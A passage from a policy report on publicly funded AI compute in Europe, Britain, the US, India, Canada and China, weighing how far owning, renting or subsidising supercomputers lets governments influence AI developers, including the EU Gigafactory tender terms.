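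Closing the gap would be very expensive for governments. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. LUMI's purchase price of about €145 million would cover less than two hours of that spending. Much of the money comes from five American companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, enough to build roughly ten Gigafactories at the EU's estimate of at least €4–5 billion each.

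### The public share of the world's AI compute

Governments were not always so far behind. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. To trace what happened next, Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They searched the web systematically, went through existing lists such as the TOP500, and looked up each machine's chips, owner and opening date. The dataset includes only machines that used AI chips and, when they opened, had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance.

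The public share of total performance in the dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The rest belongs to machines with mixed ownership or substantial government funding. The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, compared with 2.7 for the leading company machines. By March 2025 the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, Colossus 1.

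Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. They found about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset's 15% public share is probably too high. If the dataset included every public machine and missed only private ones, the public share of world capacity would have been 15% of 10–20%, or 1.5–3%. The true share probably lay between that range and 15%. The fall in the public share since 2019 is much more certain than its level, because the fall is too large for a few missing machines to explain.

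Epoch AI's newest figures show public capacity still falling behind private capacity. Its latest breakdown by sector, which still ends in 2025, puts the private share at 80% and shows total public capacity growing 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private capacity. If the public share started at 15% in March 2025 and both rates continued, it would be about 8% by the end of 2026. Separate Epoch AI data on chip ownership show that the five large American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments, universities and all other companies held the remaining 29%.

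Individual public machines are tiny compared with the global supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. JUPITER represents about 0.12% of that and LUMI about 0.02%. Epoch's earlier estimate of just over 15 million, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, would raise JUPITER's share only to 0.16%. If LUMI opened today, it would be too small to enter the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, and JUPITER would only just qualify.

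### The scale objection

These numbers raise a serious objection to using public compute as a governance lever. Frontier developers have far more compute than any public machine could give them, so they can avoid the owner's conditions by not applying for access.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five developers it tracks each used between 615,000 (SpaceXAI) and 1,743,000 (OpenAI) H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. All of JUPITER's compute would have added 4% to SpaceXAI's and 1.4% to OpenAI's. Neither company would be likely to delay a release or accept unwelcome testing in exchange for such a small increase.

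The objection applies even to frontier developers that rely on others for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Anthropic also rents from SpaceXAI, a competitor. A supplier of much of a developer's compute may have considerable influence over that developer, but these suppliers are currently private companies, which a government can influence only through regulation. A government would have needed about seven supercomputers the size of JUPITER to supply a tenth of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years.

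The objection therefore seems right about frontier developers. There are three replies to it, all of them arguments that public machines matter for other developers or other risks.

### Developers with less money

Most AI developers are not frontier companies, and teams such as Tilde and OpenEuroLLM need public machines. The owner of a public machine can influence these teams in ways that it cannot influence OpenAI.

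But these teams lack money more than access to chips. The five frontier developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of all those sold by then. Cloud companies rent out some of the rest to anyone who can pay, so a well-funded mid-sized developer can avoid a public owner's conditions almost as easily as a frontier company can. The reply holds for universities, non-profit projects and small firms that want to train large models from scratch. But their models have so far been much too small to raise the concerns that frontier models do, which limits how much an owner can improve safety by influencing these groups.

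### Falling compute requirements

Another reply is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, so a public machine too small for today's frontier may be large enough later. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example. In 2025 a European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the legal news service Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute".

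In 100 days at 35% utilisation, JUPITER can do about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the estimated compute for the frontier run of 2026. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, JUPITER could match the capability of that run in less than two years. If it falls by only half each year, this would take nearly three years.

An owner should therefore not assume that its users will always be harmless. Efficiency gains might let a project on a public machine reproduce a dangerous frontier capability a few years after it first appears. The owner could question the project before granting it time, which gives the owner a real but limited role in safety. Frontier companies benefit from the same gains and will have moved further ahead. Lower compute requirements also make it cheaper to rent enough private chips, so a developer the owner turns away has more alternatives.

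### Public machines and the 10^25 threshold

The third reply is that public machines can already train models that EU law treats as potentially dangerous. The table supports this for JUPITER, which could reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in two to four weeks. LUMI would need months of nearly exclusive use.

Existing grants are also approaching the size needed to train a model past the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At 35% utilisation, reaching it takes about 21 million GPU-hours on LUMI, or 8 million on H100s. OpenEuroLLM's latest grant of over 10 million GPU-hours would be enough for a single model to pass the threshold on chips as fast as the H100. The project is dividing its hours among several models, and some of its machines are slower, so it may well stay below. But anyone who allocates public compute can see from the number of hours requested whether a project could pass the threshold.

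The threshold still appears to be 10^25. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission has said that it could change the value or add further thresholds. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

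The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026. An October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards, and reports that enforcement began on 2 August. The Commission can change the threshold separately by a delegated act, so an official planning a large training run should check for one before relying on the figure.

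Passing the threshold has legal consequences. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, even if it is open-source. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify which language- or image-generating models count as general-purpose. Poro 34B, Viking 33B and TildeOpen all exceed it.

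These duties apply equally to models trained on private clusters, so the threshold gives a public owner no additional power. The owner can use it to identify which projects will have legal duties, and could ask for evidence of compliance before granting computing hours. How much this improves safety depends on how dangerous a model of that size is. In 2026, 10^25 FLOP is perhaps a fiftieth of a frontier run, and many companies can afford it. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, then at 35% utilisation LUMI would need about two years to reach it and JUPITER about four and a half months, so few projects on today's European public machines would come close.

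## The forms public compute takes in different countries

LUMI belongs to an EU body and runs in a publicly owned computing centre, but a state can also provide compute without owning a machine. It can rent time on company-owned machines, accept donated time, or subsidise researchers and firms that rent their own. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared programmes in China, the EU, France, India, Britain and the United States and found no agreement on a best model. Most governments combine several models. The choice affects governance because whoever runs a machine can see and stop the jobs on it, and under some arrangements the government does not run the machine.

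### Machines bought with public money

EuroHPC is the main example of joint ownership. The EU and the participating countries each pay about half of its costs, and they split the computing time roughly the same way, as on LUMI. Sharing gives small countries such as Estonia and Iceland a guaranteed part of a machine that they probably would not have bought alone. It also divides authority over access, so if Finland turned a project away from its share of LUMI, the team could still apply for the half that EuroHPC allocates. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) reports that companies can also take part if they commit to publishing their results.

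Britain pays for its machines on its own and has universities run them. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (AIRR) now consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, so for AI training it is slightly larger than LUMI. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives its speed as over 21 exaFLOP per second (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). That figure appears to assume 8-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips zeros. In ordinary 16-bit training, the peak is about 5.4 exaFLOP per second.

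According to *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026), the machine cost £225 million, and a committee of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, decides who may use it. About three-quarters of the time goes to academic research and the rest to companies, mostly small ones. Use is free, and the machine runs at over 90% of capacity. Start-ups backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million government venture fund, get dedicated access. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the government has promised more than £1 billion to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030.

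Switzerland has gone further than either in training a single large model. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the university ETH Zurich, runs Alps, which has 10,752 GH200 chips and cost about 100 million francs. In September 2025 the centre, ETH Zurich and its sister university EPFL released Apertus, an open model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so the run took about

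6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 17 times the compute behind TildeOpen and nearly two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At 35% utilisation, it would occupy all of Alps for about 20 days. Switzerland, a country of nine million people, can therefore train a model close to that threshold if it is willing to give one project the whole machine for that long.

Apertus was well behind the frontier when it was released, but it is relevant to governance because of how the Swiss made it. The developers published their code and their methods for assembling the training data, and they excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. These choices did not have to be imposed as conditions of access, because the public institutions that ran the machine were also building the model. A state that takes this approach has thorough control over one model, but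 other developers do not have to follow its example.

### The United States

The US Energy Department owns three of the four fastest supercomputers in the June 2026 TOP500 ranking: El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). El Capitan mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. Outside scientists can compete for time on Frontier, but none of the three was meant to meet the everyday needs of university AI researchers.

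The National Science Foundation set up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in January 2024. It combines time on federal machines with contributions from 26 corporate and non-profit partners, including cloud credits from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) puts the federal contribution at $30 million and the private one at $80 million. By that count, companies supplied nearly three-quarters of the pilot's value, though donors may overvalue their credits.

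The pilot was small for such a large country. Nagar and Eaves calculate that it offered about 3.77 exaFLOP per second, which they equate with roughly 5,000 H100s. At the H100's usual 16-bit speed, it is closer to 3,800 H100s, which is less compute than LUMI has. In 2025 the Foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre for NAIRR, with up to $35 million over five years. That is enough for staff and coordination but not for many chips. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose policy information runs to August 2026, still describe NAIRR as a pilot.

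The larger American effort is now the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven research, and to set strict standards for vetting users. A month earlier, the department had announced plans to build Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle. The machine would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so it would match about 225,000 H100s. That is nine times JUPITER's capacity but only about 15% of Colossus 2's.

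Under the department's 2025 partnerships, companies invest in these machines and use some of the capacity in return. A government gets a much larger machine for its money this way, but its partner has rights of its own, so the government cannot refuse it access as it could an applicant. Leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed agreements to work on the Genesis Mission, mainly as suppliers of models and expertise. The department may have some influence over them as a customer, but it would have that influence without owning a supercomputer.

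### India and Canada

India's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, subsidises time on accelerators owned by private data-centre companies. The companies offer them through a government portal, which listed more than 38,000 by March 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies choose the accelerators they want and apply for a subsidy of up to 40% of the price. In their 2024 survey, Davies and Vipra put subsidy funding at about $600 million and noted that users may not resell their hours.

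The 38,000 chips are of several kinds and spread over many sites, so no developer could train one model on all of them. The figure counts capacity that companies offer for rent, whether or not anyone is using it. India also has publicly owned scientific supercomputers, the PARAM series, but the portal provides much more AI compute.

Canada uses nearly every method at once. In December 2024 the federal government allocated C$2 billion, with up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million for organisations that build or expand AI data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for compute. The 2025 budget added C$925.6 million over five years for large public AI infrastructure. The first big award, of up to C$240 million, went to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. Cohere was to buy capacity in a new Canadian data centre run by the American cloud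 company CoreWeave.

Canada's mix of approaches spreads the risk of choosing badly, but gives the government more influence over some users than others. The government can refuse a project access to a public machine. It can negotiate terms with a company like Cohere before paying, but has much less to bargain with afterwards. A small firm that claims back part of its cloud bill has little contact with the government beyond its application and invoices.

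### China

China has the most ambitious plan for directing compute nationally. Its National Integrated Computing Power Network, launched in 2021, is meant to let researchers and firms pay to use a connected system of data centres and supercomputers, much as they pay for electricity. The network includes the East Data, West Computing programme, which builds data centres in western provinces, where clean energy is cheaper, to serve users in the east. Chinese cities have also launched more than 30 "intelligent computing centres", according to Nagar and Eaves.

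In China, local governments make many of the decisions. Cities issue compute vouchers that cut costs by 40–50% for AI start-ups and researchers, and provinces and cities usually require recipients to be based locally. Davies and Vipra also list registration of large language models among the country's conditions of access. This comes closest to a safety condition in any of these programmes' basic terms, but it probably adds little because Chinese law already requires providers of public-facing generative AI to meet rules on training data and security assessment, whoever supplies their compute.

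American export controls may give the Chinese state more influence than the size of its discounts suggests. When good chips are scarce, a firm that loses its public allocation may not be able to replace it at a reasonable price. But Davies and Vipra found that the controls hurt start-ups more than large companies, which could stockpile the best chips. So even in China, the developers who most need the state's compute are unlikely to have the most capable models.

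### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Capacity | Cost | Who decides on use | What the state can refuse or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | JUPITER about 24,000 H100-equivalents, LUMI about 4,600 | About €7 billion for 2021–27 | EuroHPC and the participating countries, about half each | Can refuse projects; asks companies to publish results |
| UK, AIRR | Isambard-AI about 5,400 H100-equivalents, plus Zenith | £225 million for Isambard-AI, £36 million for the Cambridge expansion | A UKRI committee; separate access for Sovereign AI's companies | Can refuse projects and favour national priorities |
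| Switzerland, Alps | About 10,700 H100-equivalents | About 100 million francs | The national computing centre | Can refuse projects; public universities can build models themselves |
| US, NAIRR pilot | About 3,800 H100-equivalents | $30 million federal, $80 million private | The National Science Foundation, with contributors | Can refuse applicants and expect open science; donors still run their own clouds |
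| US, Genesis Mission | Existing laboratory machines; Solstice planned at about 225,000 H100-equivalents | Shared with companies | The Energy Department, with shares for its partners | Can vet users of its platform; has less say over its partners' share |
| India | More than 38,000 mixed accelerators on offer | About $600 million for subsidies | Officials approve users, who choose their chips | Can refuse the discount and forbid resale |
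| Canada | No single total | C$2 billion, plus C$925.6 million from 2025 | Varies by part of the programme | Can refuse machine time or money; can negotiate terms for large grants |
| China | More than 30 city centres, plus national machines | No single budget | Central planners, provinces and cities | Can require a local base and model registration |

The rows measure different things. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that a national supercomputer, a private training cluster and a cloud region provide different kinds of access, and that a machine's ranking does not show that outsiders can use it. 5,400 chips in one room in Bristol may be more useful than 38,000 scattered across India to someone who wants to train a large model, but the Indian arrangement is probably better for several hundred start-ups that need eight chips each.

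### What ownership, rental and subsidy give the state

A state that owns its machine has the most direct control over it. Government staff or a public university run the scheduler, so the state can inspect a job and stop it without asking a company. The drawback is that the machine starts to age as soon as it opens. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500, and Cambridge's older machine, Dawn, fell from 92nd to 117th. Cambridge installed Dawn in 2023 and had replaced it with Zenith by June 2026, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. Public machines fall behind the largest private sites even faster. If private capacity keeps growing at its recent pace, a public machine that opens with 1% of the largest site's capacity will have about 0.3% a year later.

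Buying is also slow and exposed to politics. Machines like Isambard-AI usually take three to five years to build, though Bristol finished it in under two. In Edinburgh, the Labour government that took office in 2024 halted a planned £900 million supercomputer. A successor is now in procurement and should open in the first quarter of 2028, according to EPCC (2026), the University of Edinburgh's computing centre. A buyer can also choose the wrong hardware. Edinburgh's current national machine, ARCHER2, has conventional processors but no GPUs, so it is poorly suited to AI. Some of the people Davies and Vipra interviewed called it the "wrong bet".

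Rented or donated capacity can be ready within months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch the NAIRR pilot, and it met the deadline. The government also did not have to guess which chips researchers would want in five years. But a company that provides cloud capacity, such as Microsoft, keeps control of it. The Foundation can choose which researchers receive credits, while the company sets the terms of use, sees the computing jobs and decides whether to donate again. If the company is foreign, its own government may also interfere. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models, Olson reports, and it could presumably restrict access to rented chips in a similar way.

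Subsidies reach the most users for the least administrative effort, but they also tell the state the least about those users, because officials see only an application and later a bill. Refusing a subsidy is also a weaker threat than refusing time on a public machine, because the user can still pay full price for the same chips from the same company. For a project like TildeOpen, with computing worth roughly €2.3 million, losing a 40% subsidy would cost about €0.9 million, while losing free time on a public machine would cost the whole amount.

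Free access to a public supercomputer is in effect a 100% subsidy, except that the state can also see the work and stop it. These two powers matter most for safety, and only a state that owns the machine gets them automatically. A state that rents compute can try to get them by contract. A state that subsidises compute could require cloud companies to report large or suspicious jobs, but that would be regulation, and it would work just as well for customers who receive no subsidy.

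Ownership is therefore the best form for a government that wants close control over a modest number of projects, but it is a poor way to supply a whole economy. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster of GPUs, software and technical help. A subsidy can provide these without a new building. Subsidies are a sensible way to meet that need, but they are unlikely to give a government much influence over safety.

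### Public compute as a commons

Most of the governments above justify their spending as a way to support science, growth or independence from foreign suppliers. Some researchers argue instead that public compute can reduce a few large companies' control over AI.

Nagar and Eaves make an economic case for public compute. Universities and non-profit organisations produce knowledge that anyone can use without paying, so they cannot recover the cost of expensive chips through sales. Economists call such knowledge a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of it. Nagar and Eaves argue that compute, though not itself a public good, has become a necessary input to public goods, much like a laboratory, and that governments should fund it for the same reason.

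In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra are more concerned with power. When only a few companies can afford to train large models, those companies choose which questions researchers study. Scientists leave universities for companies that have the chips, so fewer people can check those companies' claims independently. Work that earns little money, including some AI safety research, may not happen. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported their research, campaigns for "public AI", so this is partly an advocate's case, but the loss of independent expertise is a problem for regulators. *People's Compute* (2025) goes further and argues that protecting human autonomy requires democratic influence over AI's infrastructure as well as ways to challenge particular applications.

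The term "commons" has a more specific meaning than public funding. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, and identified eight principles that such arrangements tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI and counts NAIRR and EuroHPC among the arrangements that pool compute. In his account, the principle that most distinguishes a commons from a company or a regulator is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.

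EuroHPC meets several of Ostrom's principles. It defines who may use its machines, LUMI's countries receive time in proportion to what they paid, and operators meter use and cut the allocations of projects that fall behind. But governments and EU institutions make the rules, so a doctoral student in Tartu who depends on LUMI has no vote on its policies. At most, EuroHPC is a commons whose members are states. Isambard-AI, where a UKRI committee ranks applications against government priorities, is ordinary public provision. Vouchers for private clouds are even further from Ostrom's model, because the recipients share only a source of money.

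Giving users more say might make a programme fairer without making it safer. People who share a supercomputer want short queues and simple forms, and safety checks lengthen both. But users would also be the first to hear of a colleague's reckless project, and they might enforce a rule they had helped to write more willingly than one from a ministry. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger, because no large public machine has yet given its users that much power.

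### Where the money goes

Governments that build public supercomputers to counterbalance large technology companies usually start by paying some of those companies large sums. Nvidia designed Isambard-AI's chips and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the machine. The British government lists AMD, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Nvidia as partners in AIRR. Canada's grant to Cohere was to pay for capacity from CoreWeave, and India's subsidies help data-centre companies install mostly American-designed chips.

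Davies and Vipra call this problem value capture, and it can involve suppliers or users. Suppliers gain when governments compete for the same scarce chips. Some interviewees said that insisting on hardware specifically for AI makes this worse, because few companies sell it and the buyer loses bargaining power. Users gain when they train a product on a public machine and keep all the profit. Silo AI trained models on LUMI and was later sold to AMD, which had supplied LUMI's chips, so that case involved both a user and a supplier.

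The criticism is right about where the money goes, but the amount is easy to exaggerate. Isambard-AI's chips equal about 0.03% of the H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so Nvidia's sales would have been almost the same if Britain had bought nothing. A machine this small can also do very little to reduce Nvidia's dominance. The figure therefore weakens the claim that public compute counters incumbents as much as the claim that it entrenches them.

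A better defence of these programmes is the work they make possible. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% of Isambard-AI's users said they were doing work they could not have done without free access. Users have an incentive to say this, but the figure is plausible for academics with small budgets. Olson also argues that independence is a matter of degree, since Nvidia itself depends on TSMC and ASML. A government that buys chips it could not have made can at least decide what runs on them.

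Governments can also buy from more than one supplier. Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips and was funded by a £36 million investment that was intended to increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). LUMI chose AMD earlier, and its users' work on AMD software has made later switches from Nvidia easier. AMD is also an American company that relies on TSMC, so buying from it improves a government's bargaining position more than its independence. Davies and Vipra suggest reserving part of a public machine for testing hardware from smaller firms. This would help newcomers more directly, but researchers would have less dependable capacity.

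A state can ask the users of public compute for something in return. In early 2025 Davies and Vipra found that programmes seldom took a share of profits or equity. Britain's Sovereign AI fund now both invests in start-ups and gives them time on Isambard-AI, so taxpayers may recover some of the value if a company succeeds. An investor can also ask how a company tests its models, and it keeps some influence after the computing time runs out. But the fund needs its companies to grow, so it may be reluctant to press for precautions that delay a product.

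Davies and Vipra do not expect public compute to break up the market by itself. They want competition authorities to act as well, for example by requiring dominant firms to give fair access to technologies such as Nvidia's CUDA. Such a rule would apply to Nvidia even if the government bought none of its chips.

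## What a government can demand when it buys compute

A government that buys compute can set terms before it signs, while suppliers are still competing for its money. In the summer of 2026, EuroHPC was arranging two kinds of purchase. It bought a machine, LUMI-AI, to replace LUMI, and it invited companies to build up to seven AI Gigafactories, from which European governments would buy computing time without owning the facilities. An owner can change the access rules later, but a government that only buys time mostly has to get what it wants into the contract.

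### Buying a machine: LUMI-AI

On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC JU (2026) announced a €387.8 million contract with the French manufacturer Bull to supply, install and maintain a supercomputer. EuroHPC pays half from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and a consortium of Finland, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the rest. Bull will build the machine with AMD processors and MI430X accelerators.

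EuroHPC chose Finland to host LUMI-AI in December 2024 and opened the tender in May 2025. Going from tender to contract took 15 months. At its recent pace, the largest private AI site would grow more than fourfold in that time. Users should get access to LUMI-AI in the second half of 2027.

EuroHPC expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity for about 2.7 times the price. If that capacity is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, LUMI-AI will match about 46,000 H100s, nearly twice JUPITER's capacity. If it is measured in 8-bit arithmetic, which LUMI's chips run no faster than 16-bit, LUMI-AI will match closer to 23,000.

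LUMI-AI's partners divide computing time in proportion to what they invest. According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), Norway pays €20.4 million of the LUMI AI Factory's budget of just over €612 million, which covers services as well as hardware. That is 3.3% of the total and 6.7% of the half that the countries fund, and Norway receives just over 3% of the machine. This share still exceeds the capacity of Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer.

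Bull's contract is for hardware, so it does not need to specify who may use the machine or for what. EuroHPC and the six countries can write those rules separately and tighten them in 2028 or 2030 without asking Bull. But they have to agree among themselves, and a country with 3% of the computing time is unlikely to set the rules for everyone. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland helped pay for LUMI but are not in the new consortium, so they will have no national share of LUMI-AI to allocate.

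### Buying time: the Gigafactory tender

Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that EU law let EuroHPC support Gigafactories either by contributing to the cost of the computing equipment or by promising to buy computing time once the equipment was running. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time. The winning companies must finance construction themselves. Public payments begin only when a facility has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they continue for five years.

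EuroHPC describes the public role as that of an anchor customer, a large buyer whose advance commitment helps a facility to raise private money. EuroHPC JU divided the tender into two lots:

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 |
| EU money in phase 1, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
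| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU money in phase 2, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least equal to the EU's | At least equal to the EU's |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Only about €1 billion of the programme's roughly €30 billion is committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). That is the EU's phase 1 money, spread across the seven projects. The EU's other €4 billion depends on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to settle. The rest would come from matching national money and the more than €20 billion of private investment that EuroHPC JU anticipates (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

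If all seven projects open at the phase 1 minimum, they will have 220,000 H100-equivalents between them, about 15% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in late 2026. Phase 2 would raise the minimum to 600,000.

These minimums are also easier to meet than they sound. EuroHPC counts chips in H100 equivalents, using an index that rates one Nvidia B200 at 3.20 and one chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system at 7.26. A bidder could reach 100,000 with 31,250 B200s or about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips. The index gives 60% of its weight to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, and the H100 scores zero for 4-bit, which it doesn't support. A B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 16-bit training, so 31,250 of them would match about 70,000 H100s. A 16-bit training run that would take five and a half months on 100,000 H100s would take nearly eight months on those B200s.

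EuroHPC has tried to protect itself against falling prices. For phase 2, it will update each bidder's original price with a formula:

new price = original price × (0.8 × inflation ratio × compute price ratio + 0.2)

The compute price ratio tracks commercial cloud prices for three leading chips, adjusted for their speed. If general prices rise by 10% and the cost of renting compute halves, the formula gives 0.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.64. The public would then pay 64% of the original price, while market rates would have fallen to 50% of theirs. The operator keeps some of the savings from better chips, but the public gets most of them without another competition.

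### The timetable and the bidders

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The original deadline was still three weeks away, and companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids is weak evidence that they had lost interest.

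The next delay came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU extended the Lot 1 deadline to February so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit money. Lot 2 closed on 3 December, but the number of bids does not appear to be public yet. EuroHPC had planned to select the winners in early 2027, which now leaves little time to evaluate the Lot 1 bids.

Several groups have announced plans to bid:

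- Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have formed a Nordic-Baltic team, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.
- A Spanish group includes Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, a state technology agency and the Catalan government. In September, Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines.
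- Polarise (2026), a European cloud company, said in August that it intended to join a consortium.

The delay over national budgets points to the power that host governments have over Gigafactory bids. EuroHPC will consider a bid only if the proposed host country has formally promised money, so a government can block a Gigafactory on its territory from receiving EU support by declining to pay. It could presumably also ask for something in return for its promise, but it would have to do so before EuroHPC signs the contract.

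### How much of a Gigafactory the public would control

The EU may pay at most 17% of the cost of a Gigafactory's computing equipment, and national governments must at least match that amount. Together they would normally cover up to 34%. Governments can add more, but then they have to satisfy the EU's rules on state aid.

If public bodies covered a third of the equipment cost and paid the same price for computing time as everyone else, they would get well under a third of the time. The operator also has to pay for land, buildings, electricity and staff, and its investors expect a return. EuroHPC wants a bulk discount, which would increase the public share somewhat.

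The bidders' prices are not public, but the share in phase 1 can be estimated for a facility of the minimum size that runs continuously for five years, or 43,800 hours:

public share = public money ÷ (H100-equivalents × 43,800 × price per hour)

| Phase 1 | EU and national money | Share at €1 per H100-equivalent hour | Share at €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, 25,000 H100-equivalents | €200 million | 18% | 9% |
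| Lot 2, 40,000 H100-equivalents | €400 million | 23% | 11% |

The public's real share could easily be lower. EuroHPC awards extra points for larger facilities but doesn't pay more for them, so a consortium that builds twice the minimum roughly halves the public's share. The 17% cap could also limit the EU's payment. The EU can pay its full €200 million for phase 1 of a large project only if the computing equipment costs at least €1.2 billion. It can pay the full €1 billion over both phases only if the equipment costs at least €5.9 billion, more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate of €4–5 billion for an entire Gigafactory.

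Much of the public's computing time will also go to using existing models. EuroHPC is buying three layers of managed services. Layer 1 is access to the hardware, Layer 2 adds tools for developing and training models, and Layer 3 offers ready-made models and applications, mainly for public administrations and small firms. In phase 1, Layer 3 accounts for half of the public's time in Lot 1 and 40% in Lot 2. At €1 an hour, a minimum-sized Lot 1 facility would leave the equivalent of about 2,300 H100s for training and development, half of what LUMI has. Public users could save up their hours for a short, large run, if the operator can fit it in.

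Phase 1 of a large Gigafactory would cost the public about €400 million, slightly more than Bull's contract for LUMI-AI. Public bodies get all the time on LUMI-AI, which has between 23,000 and 46,000 H100-equivalents. They would get perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the time on the Gigafactory's 40,000. But the Gigafactory price includes electricity, staff and services, and LUMI-AI's full budget is €612 million. Even so, owning a machine probably gets the public more hours per euro, as well as more control.

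The case for Gigafactories rests on the computing time that the state doesn't buy. Private investors would pay for most of a facility that European companies could use, and the state would not be left with an old machine. That may be good industrial policy, but a minority share of computing time gives the state little influence over AI developers. Most of what the public can demand has to come from the terms of the tender.

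### What bidders have to promise

Those terms are strict, and most concern sovereignty, which EuroHPC JU defines as Europe's ability to master key technologies and keep control of the facilities.

**Control.** Every bid needs a lead company, called the coordinator, that has real authority over the project and is controlled by EU citizens or EU-based entities. The hosting organisation must be established in an EU country, and the facility must be located in one. The control test covers vetoes, board seats and commercial or financial ties as well as majority ownership. It still applies after the contract is signed, and EuroHPC may have to terminate the contract if a company from an ineligible country takes over.

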